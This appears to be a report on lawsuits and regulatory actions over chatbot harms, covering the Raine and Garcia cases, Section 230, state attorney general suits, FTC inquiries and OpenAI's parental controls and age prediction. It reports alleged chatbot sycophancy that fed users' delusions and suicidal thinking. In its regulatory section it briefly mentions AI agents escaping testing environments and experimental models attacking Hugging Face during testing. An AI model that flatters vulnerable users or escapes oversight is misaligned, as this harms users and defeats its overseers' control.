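The warning claims would require less of OpenAI, which could add a notice without retraining the model. The Raines say OpenAI should have told families about emotional dependence and the limits of its safety features, and that such a warning would have let them supervise Adam's use. But they would still have to persuade a jury that they would have seen the warning and acted on it.

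### Causation and OpenAI's defence

To win damages for the death, the Raines must prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in it. It need not be the only cause, but it must be more than a trivial one, and a defendant is generally not liable if the same harm would have happened anyway. Courts have also traditionally, with some exceptions, treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. Much of the complaint is therefore about what OpenAI could foresee.

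OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's argument that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm.

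The misuse argument seems the weakest of these. Manufacturers have to anticipate foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and that some were in distress. The history of suicidal thoughts is a stronger argument because it bears directly on what would have happened without the chatbot, but a product can still make an existing danger worse.

OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that its safeguard worked and the user ignored it, while the Raines can cite them as evidence that the system repeatedly recognised an emergency and kept talking. A jury would need the whole transcript to choose between those readings, including what ChatGPT wrote immediately after each referral.

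Later plaintiffs have brought cases in which it would be harder for OpenAI to blame prior risk factors. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the families, announced a suit in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who it alleges had no history of mental health problems. The group says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If this is correct, OpenAI would have to offer another explanation for the death or dispute the evidence that the chatbot influenced him.

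### Damages and injunctions

The Raines seek money for their own loss, for Adam's suffering before he died and for economic losses. They also want punitive damages, which require proof that the company consciously disregarded users' safety. That is much harder to prove than carelessness, which is why so much of the complaint is about the allegation that Altman cut short safety testing to launch GPT-4o sooner.

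An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and it is the only one of these remedies that can directly require changes to the product. The Raines asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm and regular audits by an independent monitor. If a judge granted all of that, OpenAI would be legally required to keep several guardrails that it now keeps by choice. But judges are often reluctant to supervise engineering, and OpenAI could argue that it has already made most of the changes.

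Courts can act quickly when the request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Within about a week, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account voluntarily, and the order made that suspension binding for a few weeks.

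### Garcia and the free-speech defence

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI) and the two founders of Character Technologies. Her lawyers called it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. It compared the case to earlier suits, most of which failed, that blamed songs, films and video games for suicide or violence. It also argued that damages would restrict the public's right to receive lawful speech.

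In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She declined to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a model should count as expression. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, so it can still raise a free-speech defence later.

Many accounts made the ruling sound broader than it was. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* makes the broader claim in its title. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the case, reads the decision to mean that the chatbot's outputs are not protected because no human intended them. In a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett expressed doubts over whether the First Amendment covers an algorithm's choices when no person makes them, and Conway drew on those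 doubts. But she only declined to decide that the outputs are speech and did not rule that they aren't. She also did not find that the app caused Sewell's death, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

The decision mattered more for keeping Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in the case. According to Tech Justice Law, Conway kept Google as a defendant because the complaint sufficiently alleged that it had substantially helped Character.AI and knew of the dangers. A start-up's investors and executives have more reason to ask about safety when they may be liable themselves.

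Garcia settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, as did other families who had sued them. The parties did not disclose the terms. The settlement ended her case before a jury could hear it or an appeals court could review Conway's ruling on speech.

The question has come up again in Florida, where a woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man who died in the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

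Even a ruling that chatbot output is speech would not end such cases, because people can be liable for what they say. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court held that the state could not punish a man for encouraging others to commit suicide, but could punish him for assisting them, including through words. By analogy, a chatbot maker might have a good defence against a claim about bleak philosophical conversation, but a poor one if the model gave practical help.

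### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue the author but not Facebook. The law does not protect a service from claims over material that it created or developed, even in part.

A chatbot composes its own sentences, so most plaintiffs argue that the statute does not apply. In the Florida State litigation, the family's lawyers contend that OpenAI helps create and develop what ChatGPT writes, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. AI companies can respond that a model only recombines text other people wrote. That argument seems weak when a reply is tailored to one teenager's messages. It is more plausible when a chatbot repeats a web page nearly word for word, or when a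 user wrote the character that caused the harm, as Character.AI allows.

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) said in June that courts had rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. Garcia is weak support for that claim, because Character Technologies did not rely on the statute when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case. Social media cases are better evidence, since the defence ought to be stronger where users write the posts. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that a California judge had again refused to let the statute block claims that the platforms harmed young users, and had sent three cases to trial.

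Lawyers who advise companies read these decisions more cautiously. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* argues that the decisions narrow the immunity without removing it, and that defendants can still contest duty, injury and causation. It cites a New York case where a federal judge dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because the state's product-liability law requires physical injury. A user who became dependent on a chatbot but suffered no physical harm could lose for the same reason.

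### The murder-suicide cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut after months of talking to ChatGPT. Both estates sued OpenAI in December 2025. First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, filed in state court in San Francisco, and Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's, filed in federal court. Both lawsuits allege that ChatGPT confirmed and elaborated on Soelberg's belief that people around him, including his mother, were plotting against him.

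OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case, arguing that the state case covered the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way. A failure to warn also depends on which risk the company knew about, and the risk to Soelberg may have differed from the risk to his mother.

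The ruling was procedural, and Seeborg made no finding about ChatGPT. Because of the ruling, OpenAI must defend two cases about the same conversations at once, under different rules of evidence.

As far as the complaints show, Adams never used ChatGPT. That makes her estate's case legally harder than the Raines', because courts are generally more reluctant to hold a company responsible for what a customer does to someone else. Plaintiffs face the same difficulty over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people. Edelson (2026), the law firm that also represents the Raines, filed seven federal suits against OpenAI and Altman over the shooting in April.

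### A growing docket

The number of cases has risen quickly. *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) counted 13 product-liability suits as of 7 November 2025, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone faced about two dozen by late July 2026, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge the total could soon reach 50 or more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five more private complaints on 13 and 14 October, alongside suits by eight states.

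The lawsuits also cover a wider range of subjects now. One of the October complaints is a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in another case that month, parents alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medication that was keeping her alive.

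Most of the California cases are now coordinated, which lets one judge rule once on questions they all share. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (3 February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines' and First County Bank's. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* later put the number at 19.

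OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. They had reason to oppose it because the order also paused every case until a coordinating judge took over. Until then, no one could file new motions over evidence or further challenge the complaints. No trial date in the coordinated cases is publicly known, and Swift reported that the litigation could last for years.

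### Discovery, insurance and settlement

If a case survives the early motions, it enters discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Plaintiffs can then compel what Hawley could only request in his letters. The lawyers who sought to coordinate the cases told the Superior Court of California to expect terabytes of electronic data and testimony from company staff. An engineer's message warning that a model flatters suicidal users, for example, could determine whether a jury awards punitive damages.

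Discovery can improve a product, because executives who expect to explain a decision under oath have a reason to make one they can defend. It can also make staff reluctant to write down their worries. It is painful for families, because a company that argues the user was already at risk is entitled to ask for medical records, school files and private messages.

Each suit also strengthens the next one. OpenAI could say in early 2025 that it did not foresee a death like Adam Raine's, but it could hardly say so about a similar death in 2026, after the Raines had described the danger in a public complaint. Doing nothing therefore becomes riskier for a company once the first family has sued, even if that family loses.

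Insurance also gives companies a reason to add safeguards, though a less visible one. An insurer that expects to pay for chatbot injuries can charge more, ask what safeguards exist or refuse cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. California also bars insurers from covering punitive damages, so a company found to have knowingly endangered children would have to pay those damages itself. However, there is little public evidence that an insurer has made any chatbot company add a particular guardrail.

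The decision to settle depends partly on how much a company expects to lose across all its cases. In 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube in a social media addiction case, according to the Lanier Law Firm. If a chatbot company thinks it has a 10% chance of losing that much in each case, its expected loss is $30 million across 50 cases, which a large AI company can absorb, but $6 billion across 10,000. A guardrail that prevents future claims is worth far more when there are 10,000 cases, so the number of potential plaintiffs may affect product decisions more than the size of any one award.

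Families who settle may value a company's promises about its product more than the payment, but they have to bargain for those promises. Confidentiality usually prevents outsiders from checking whether the company keeps them.

### Can a new guardrail be used as evidence?

A company that adds parental controls after a death might worry that a jury will see the change as an admission that the old product was unsafe. Legal rules meant to remove this worry do so unevenly.

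Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a company's later safety measure to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. They may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that the precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. California's rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, covers only negligence and other culpable conduct. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk more lawsuits, just to avoid creating evidence.

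OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raines' suit. In that case, which is in state court, the controls could be evidence that the earlier design was defective, but not that OpenAI was negligent. The judge would have to tell jurors to consider the controls for one claim and ignore them for the other, or exclude the evidence as too prejudicial. In the Lyons case, which is in federal court, the rule would exclude the evidence on both claims.

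Both rules also protect only measures taken after the injury in question. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, so the rules cover them in a case over the death of Adam Raine, who died that April, but not in a case over an injury in 2026. In the later case, the plaintiff could argue that the controls were inadequate, and OpenAI could cite them as evidence that it took care.

The rules probably discourage few guardrails. OpenAI acted quickly in the state whose rule protects it less, much as the court in Ault predicted companies would. The rules may do more to discourage candour. Many federal courts protect the safety change but not the internal analysis that led to it, so a company may prefer to fix a fault without recording why.

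### The limits of litigation

Lawsuits are slow compared with how quickly the products they concern change. Federal courts consolidated the social media cases in 2022, and the first state trial was not due to begin until January 2026, according to *California Cases To Watch In 2026*. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than two years after launching it. Jurors who decide whether that model was defective may never have used anything like it.

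Settlements prolong the delay for everyone else because they set no precedent. The next family has to argue from the beginning about whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech. Trials are expensive and painful, so each family has good reason to accept a settlement. The company has good reason to offer the most to families with the strongest cases, so the cases most likely to produce a clear rule are also among the most likely to settle.

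Some claims never reach a public court. Private arbitration, which Character.AI sought in Jane Doe's case, binds only the parties. Other plaintiffs may win but collect little, which has been a real risk since Character.AI's bankruptcy.

An award of damages also does not oblige a company to change anything. A company can pay and keep the feature if the feature earns more than the claims cost. Keeping it is less attractive when the harm is a child's death and the next jury can award punitive damages, but the company still decides. An injunction would take that decision away. In the Raines' complaint, an injunction depends largely on the unfair competition claim, which has had far less attention than the claims about defective design.

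## What can regulators and state attorneys general do without a new law?

State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use existing laws to bring claims much like the Raines' unfair competition claim. They do not have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death; it can be enough to show that a company called its product safe for teenagers when it was not. By early December 2026, at least 11 states had sued OpenAI and at least two had sued Character.AI, though no court is publicly known to have decided any of these cases. Officials have also demanded records, published letters with deadlines, and negotiated with OpenAI over its governance.

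### Information orders

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order a company to answer written questions about its business, even if nobody suspects it of breaking the law. A company that refuses risks a court order and daily penalties. The FTC normally uses the answers for a public report, and combines or anonymises company data to protect trade secrets.

The FTC's commissioners voted 3-0 to issue the September 2025 orders, which went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, enforce age limits and use what people tell their chatbots. It also asked how they test for harm, before and after release, and what they tell parents about the risks. If a company's answers showed that it had measured a harm to teenagers and told parents nothing about it,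 an investigator could start building a deception case from them.

The FTC is not known to have published any findings from these orders. It questioned social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024, but a later study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took about a year.

The FTC has since opened an investigation that could lead to enforcement. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of the press coverage, adds that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, and that neither CBS nor ABC specified the conduct being investigated.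 CBS News mentioned AI agents that had escaped from testing environments and carried out cyberattacks, so the inquiry may have little to do with teenagers' conversations with chatbots.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, and every state has a similar law. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives consumers if it says or leaves out something that is likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter affecting their choices, even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. If OpenAI tells parents to expect alerts and they rarely arrive, it may be liable for deception, even though the ban does not require it to offer alerts.

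The FTC brought a case of this kind in 2024 against NGL Labs, whose app let teenagers send each other anonymous messages. NGL had advertised that AI filtered out bullying. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney alleged that this was false, and NGL settled for $5 million and agreed to stop offering anonymous messaging to anyone under 18. No federal statute required that age limit. Officials obtained it by suing over NGL's advertising, even though NGL had never advertised such a limit.

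States have won far more money on the same theory. In 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they were not. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The case was about social media, but the legal question would be the same for a chatbot.

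The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order and then show that the company violated it. Facebook, for example, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Many states can seek penalties for a first violation, which is one reason their suits worry companies more.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. "We work to reduce harmful content" is much easier for a lawyer to defend than "teenagers will never see harmful content". OpenAI's public statements already read like the first example. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the October lawsuits by saying its teen safeguards are "designed to reduce exposure" to several kinds of material. OpenAI also told Platformer that "no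 system can be perfect". Both statements are probably true, but they are too vague for parents to check much.

A company that says little about safety may still lose parents to a rival that promises more, and leaving out a known danger can itself be deceptive. Consumer-protection laws usually also ban unfair practices, and that ban can cover a harmful product even if nobody made any promises about it. Unfairness is harder to prove than deception because the state has to show substantial harm and can't just compare an advertisement with the facts.

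### Letters with deadlines

An attorney general's letter creates no legal duty, but it can make a later lawsuit easier. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI, Character Technologies, xAI and other chatbot makers about sexualised conversations with children. They demanded that the companies adopt policies with guardrails against sexualising children (Tennessee Attorney General, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, 2025). The letter ended, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (404 Media, 2025). A company that received the letter will have trouble claiming later that it did not know of the problem, and a knowing violation often carries a heavier penalty.

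In December, attorneys general sent a second, broader letter. They complained of sycophantic and "delusional" output, and listed deaths of adults as well as teenagers. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, they asked for safety testing, recall procedures, clear warnings, and meetings with officials from Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm, explained that the attorneys general relied on existing duties, such as warning users of risks and not selling defective products, and called sycophantic and delusional output a "dark pattern", meaning a design that manipulates the user.

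The letter's signatories came from 38 states, not including California and Texas, and from the District of Columbia and three territories. News reports often describe it incorrectly as a letter from 42 states.

No company is publicly known to have given the commitment in the form the letter requested. Character.AI and OpenAI did announce many safety changes in this period, but they were also facing lawsuits and congressional inquiries. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that earlier in 2026 a coalition also demanded that xAI stop its chatbot Grok from generating sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

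### Subpoenas and state lawsuits

A month after signing the December letter, Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

| State | Filed | Defendant | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 8 January 2026 | Character Technologies and its founders | Marketed an app as safe for minors while exposing them to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm |
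| Pennsylvania | May 2026 | Character Technologies | Presented chatbots as licensed medical professionals |
| Florida | June 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Knowingly released an unsafe product and played down its risks |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI | Harmed children and deceived adults about ChatGPT's safety |
| California | 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | Misled the public about its controls on experimental models |
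| Oregon | November 2026 | OpenAI | Knowingly endangered teenagers |

Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies deceived the public about safety and that it broke a state data-protection law by failing to check ages or obtain parents' consent, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The state wants penalties of at least $2,000 per violation and a court order changing the company's practices, LegalReader reports. The total would depend on how a judge counts violations. If each of 10,000 young users counted as one violation, the minimum would be $20 million.

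Character.AI replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for American users under 18. This is a fair answer to the claim that the app is still dangerous, but it doesn't address what the company told parents before the change. Kentucky would have reason to want a court order even if the new limits worked perfectly, because the company can lift limits it adopted voluntarily.

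The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's announcement of its suit cites the state's Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to pose as a licensed medical professional, so the suit does not depend on a broken promise. Character.AI points to disclaimers telling users not to rely on its characters for professional advice, News From The States reported. Those disclaimers seem weak protection if a character then claims to hold a licence. But legislators presumably had human impostors in mind, and a court may have to decide whether the company is responsible for what a character claims.

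OpenAI has faced the most state action. On 12 June 2026, New York served it with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states, which numbered 42 according to *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general* (Today.Az, 2026). The attorneys general wanted documents on advertising, user retention, health data, minors, older people and sycophancy, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (ABC News, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would respond constructively and pointed to its age prediction and parental tools. The company had filed to sell shares to the public a few days earlier. Companies generally have to tell prospective investors about serious legal risks, so an investigation can hurt a company long before anyone proves wrongdoing.

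The eight states that sued in October each filed in their own courts. Platformer describes the New Mexico case against Meta as their template, and expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has added strong protections. The argument about people already in crisis is better suited to the Raines' case than to these, because a history of mental illness bears on what caused a death but not on whether OpenAI told Iowans the truth about its product.

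According to Levy, OpenAI publicly defended itself by saying that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or practical tasks, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are reassuring about typical use, but the average can be that low even if a small group uses it for hours.

OpenAI also made the fair objection that rules should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". For example, in August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with nearly every state worth up to $18 billion. Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, but the settlement did not require them to.

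Some of the states' demands go well beyond the harms they describe. Platformer cites a Reuters report that the eight states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents could easily order it to correct its claims or add safeguards for teenagers, but would find it much harder to justify restricting self-improving models.

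California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The suit concerns experimental OpenAI models that attacked the software platform Hugging Face during testing in July, not chatbot users, but it uses a familiar legal theory. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored such tests closely and then failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, a subpoena may produce little unless the attorney general is willing to enforce it in court.

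### What California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had stronger leverage over OpenAI in 2025, because either could have gone to court to block its reorganisation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure its commercial arm to raise money more easily. Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

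Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware used the negotiations to raise chatbot safety. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI about Adam Raine's death and the killing of Suzanne Adams, and told it that its safeguards had not worked. They let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the state had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Between them, the two states obtained these terms:

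- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the for-profit's board.
- OpenAI must continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.
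- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The committee's power to stop a release is the strongest of these terms, at least on paper, though only the committee's chair has to stay off the commercial board. The term on teenagers is much weaker because it does not mention age checks, parental alerts or crisis referrals. OpenAI could drop any one of them and still argue that it was taking measures. A more specific list would have been easier to enforce, but it might have tied OpenAI to the safeguards of 2025.

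### How far may officials press a company over what its chatbot says?

Attorneys general have well-established authority to enforce laws against fraud. Their authority is less certain when they ask a company to change what its chatbot says, because the First Amendment bars officials from suppressing protected speech by threatening the businesses that carry it.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in NRA v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that Vullo also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped providing cover linked to the group. The justices ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise speech and try to persuade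 a company to drop it, but may not do something that a reasonable person would take, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the speech.

Courts decide whether an official has coerced someone by considering the official's tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Most of these factors suggest coercion in a letter from an attorney general, since the sender can sue and "you will answer for it" is a warning. But an official may threaten to enforce a valid law against conduct that breaks it, so the letter's legality depends largely on what it asks the company to stop doing.

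The August 2025 letter seems fairly safe on this test, because states have long had broad power to protect children from sexual material and the signatories were not trying to suppress an opinion. Most of the December letter also looks safe. Safety tests and recall procedures are ordinary consumer-protection demands, and officials can usually require factual warnings about a product. The letter's definition of sycophantic output is more troublesome. Inside Investigator quotes it as including responses that validate doubts or fuel anger, which could describe a good deal of lawful conversation about religion, politics or a bad employer. A court would be more likely to object to an attorney general demanding that a chatbot stop agreeing with adults about such things than to a similar demand concerning a user in a mental health crisis.

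Officials have already tried to police chatbots' political answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answers deceptive and invoked the state's consumer-protection law. A year later the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). If a company advertises its chatbot as neutral, officials can use deception law to dispute that, but they then have to say what a neutral answer would be. Making that judgment is much closer to what the Court condemned in Vullo than sending a letter about chatbots flirting with children.

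A company that wants to challenge such a letter can probably get into court, since it can show the threat it received. But it may decide not to sue, especially if it already faces subpoenas from dozens of states and was thinking of removing the feature anyway. Winning may not bring much money either. After the Supreme Court's ruling, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

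Murthy v. Missouri (2024) creates a different problem for users. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. The users had no standing (the right to bring the claim) because they could not trace particular removals to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had started before much of the pressure. To get an order against future pressure, the users also had to show that it was likely to harm them again and that stopping it would help.

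An adult who lost access to a romantic chatbot after attorneys general wrote to the company that runs it would have to show that the letter caused the change in order to sue those officials. That would be difficult because chatbot companies have been under pressure from many sources. The 44 attorneys general sent their letter on 25 August 2025, the Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August, and OpenAI announced parental controls within days. A user who objected to those controls could not easily prove which event caused them, and OpenAI could keep them even if a judge ordered the attorneys general to stop sending letters.

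The December letter might make that proof easier, because the attorneys general asked each company to confirm its commitment in writing. If a company replied that it was removing a feature at their request, a user would have evidence of the specific link that was missing in Murthy. But the company's lawyers would probably advise it to say it had already planned the change.

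## Which guardrails did the companies adopt, and how do they work?

OpenAI and Character.AI, the two companies that families have sued most often, chose different ways to protect minors. OpenAI let teenagers keep using ChatGPT but limited what it would say to them and gave their parents some controls. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters. Both approaches depend on the company knowing which users are minors, because the restrictions don't apply to a teenager it mistakes for an adult.

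### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the controls start only when the other person accepts. As OpenAI explained in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a linked teen account automatically gets a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can switch the filter off.

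Parents can also set quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and turn off voice mode, image generation, memory and the use of the teenager's chats to train future models. Most of these controls have no effect until a parent changes them. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the content filter and safety alerts as on by default and quiet hours as off. Memory, which makes a chatbot easier to confide in, is also on by default in most regions.

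Linking does not let parents read conversations. They get an alert only in a few serious situations, and the alert contains no transcript. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so if the parents live apart, only one of them receives the alerts.

Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, ChatGPT notifies the parent, who then loses the controls and any later alerts. This option makes sense for a teenager whose parent is controlling or abusive, but a teenager in serious trouble can use it too. The controls therefore work best in families where the teenager agrees to them.

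The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as an adult. Both people receive a notice, and the teen protections stop. If that is wrong, OpenAI tells the account holder to verify their age to keep the protections, but a 16-year-old who doesn't want them has little reason to do so.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Parental controls protect only teenagers whose families set them up. To reach the others, OpenAI began using age prediction on 20 January 2026, with a model that estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, how they use the account over time, and the age they gave. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about.

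No single signal is strong evidence of a user's age. An account that is busy after school, quiet during lessons and full of algebra questions could belong to a teenager or a maths teacher. Companies usually train this kind of model on accounts whose owners' ages they already know. The model then scores every other account, and the company treats the user as a minor if the score is above a cut-off it has chosen. OpenAI says it applies the teen version when it is unsure, which implies a fairly cautious cut-off.

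OpenAI can move a ChatGPT account into the teen version even if its owner gave an adult's birth date at sign-up, and it can do so years later if the owner's behaviour changes. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona has confirmed the owner's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

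This spares most adults the check that the GUARD Act would impose on every adult who wants a companion chatbot. Adults whom the model wrongly flags can usually ignore the prompt and keep using the teen version. However, OpenAI analyses the behaviour of users who haven't verified their age. They can avoid this by verifying, if the option is available on their account, but then they have to give Persona a selfie or an ID.

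### An invented example of age prediction

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, and minors hold 10% of them. The model flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

| | Flagged as a minor | Treated as an adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
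| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model misses 10,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults. A third of the people it flags are adults, even though it classifies 95% of adults correctly, because there are nine times as many adults as minors. That share rises as minors become rarer, and would be nearly three-quarters if minors held only 2% of the accounts.

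The company can catch more minors by lowering the cut-off. If the model then flagged 95% of minors but also 10% of adults, it would miss 5,000 minors, half as many as before, and restrict 90,000 adults, twice as many. For each additional minor flagged, nine more adults would have to verify their age or accept a restricted chatbot.

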